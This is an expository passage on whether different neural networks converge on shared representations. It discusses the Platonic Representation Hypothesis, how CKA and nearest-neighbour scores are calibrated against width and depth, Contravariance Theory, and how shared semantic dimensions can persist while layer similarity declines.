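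Studies have found shared content without joint training. Mahner and colleagues factorised each network separately, and *Rosetta Neurons* matched units in networks that were already trained. Joint dictionaries are useful for finding candidate shared features, but the proportion of features labelled as shared is a poor estimate of how universal the networks' features are.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

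In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks share representations because they are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) differ. They gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the same items were close together in both. The vision and language models agreed more as they became more capable.

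*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also holds that representations align, but disputes the philosophical part. It argues that representations can't converge to the "reality" in question, because that reality is a probability distribution over events, not a representation.

#### How size inflates similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can seem more similar than they are. One is width. For two unrelated random representations of n images, each with d independent units of equal variance, CKA is roughly

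d / (n + d)

With n = 1,000 images, this is about 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.5 for layers of 1,000 units, even though the networks have nothing in common. The expected overlap between two sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours, regardless of layer width.

The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

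To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recomputed the highest score and repeated this 200 times. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards only 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed at about 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

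This fits the comparison of robust CNNs, where nearest-neighbour overlap was the only measure that rose with robustness on photographs from all three datasets. The problem with width may also partly explain the earlier finding that wider copies of a CNN have a higher CKA. But every pair tested here matched a vision or video model with a language model. Two vision models receive the same input, so they may well share more of their overall geometry.

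#### Whether the correction removes too much

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. The shuffled maximum comes from whichever pair of layers scores highest by chance, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. For example, the best pair might have a score of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, while another pair has a chance level of 0.4. Calibrating the best pair against its own chance level gives 0.44, but calibrating the maximum score against the maximum chance level gives 0.17. Since chance levels rise with a representation's effective number of dimensions, this can penalise larger models.

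In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, calibrated CKA still rose with size. They conclude that whether models converge on a global geometry remains an open question.

Local agreement is disputed too. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of images if the number of neighbours stays the same. At least part of this collapse occurs because the test becomes much finer as the set grows. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, overlap stayed nearly stable. Models therefore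 seem to agree more on fairly broad neighbourhoods than on the closest images.

### Whether hard tasks force networks to agree

*Contravariance Theory*, by Yamins and Nayebi, gives a mathematical argument for convergence. It defines two layers as weakly aligned if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one into the other, and strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. The main theorem shows that weak alignment implies strong alignment under certain conditions.

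The proof relies on the nonlinear function between layers. A ReLU unit switches on when its input passes zero, which puts a bend in the network's function that no linear map can remove. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, each bend in one must correspond to a bend in the other, and so to a matching unit. This applies only to units that the task uses, which are those where the images move their inputs across zero and the next layer responds to them.

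The share of matching units in a layer is then at least

m / d

where d is the number of units and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design can solve the task. If a layer has 512 units and the task requires 128, at least a quarter must match. If the task requires 500, nearly all must. A second result shows that when two minimal solutions to a hard task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are also aligned in every earlier layer.

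This may not apply well to trained image networks. They are usually far from minimal, and nobody knows m for a task like ImageNet. Their deep layers also don't meet the theorem's starting condition, because linear regression from one copy to another leaves much of the variance unexplained. Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions for nearly aligned networks, but the guarantees weaken as the mismatch grows.

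The evidence on size is mixed. Wider copies of a CNN had a higher CKA. If minimality were the main cause of agreement, widening a network for a fixed task should instead weaken that agreement. But the proportion of matching neurons falls as models grow, as expected if d rises faster than m. A more direct test of the theory would be to prune two copies to nearly the smallest size that still solves the task, then compare their units.

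### How shared dimensions coexist with falling similarity

Two networks can still share semantic dimensions in their deep layers while their similarity falls, if the shared dimensions make up a smaller proportion of those layers. Suppose two networks share ten components, each with a variance of 4, and each network also has 60 private components unrelated to the other's. If the variance of each private component rises from 0.25 in an early layer to 1 in a deep layer, the shared components' proportion of the total variance falls from about 73% to 40%.

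| Measure | Early layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| Components that the networks share | 14% | 14% |
| Variance that regression explains | 73% | 40% |
| CKA | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The deep layer still contains every shared component, but regression and CKA scores both fall because the private components have grown. The same two layers can therefore support the claims that most components are idiosyncratic, that similarity declines with depth, and that a common core survives.

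The classification task helps explain why the common core is semantic. It determines how networks separate classes but not how they arrange images within each class, as Mehrer and colleagues' copies showed. The universal dimensions in Mahner and colleagues' 162 networks vary mostly between categories, which fits this explanation. Self-supervised networks also share semantic dimensions, so labels can't be the whole reason. Their training presumably also groups images of similar objects, because those images share many visible properties.

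However, two networks can share a dimension without relying on the same features. One network might group animals mainly by their fur and another by their legs and faces. On ordinary photographs, both would have an "animal" dimension, with nearly the same images scoring highest on it. The position-by-position matches in *Rosetta Neurons* suggest that some agreement in deep layers is more specific than this, but they cover few units. Recomputing the 50 dimensions on silhouettes or inverted images would show how many of the universal dimensions depend on the same features.
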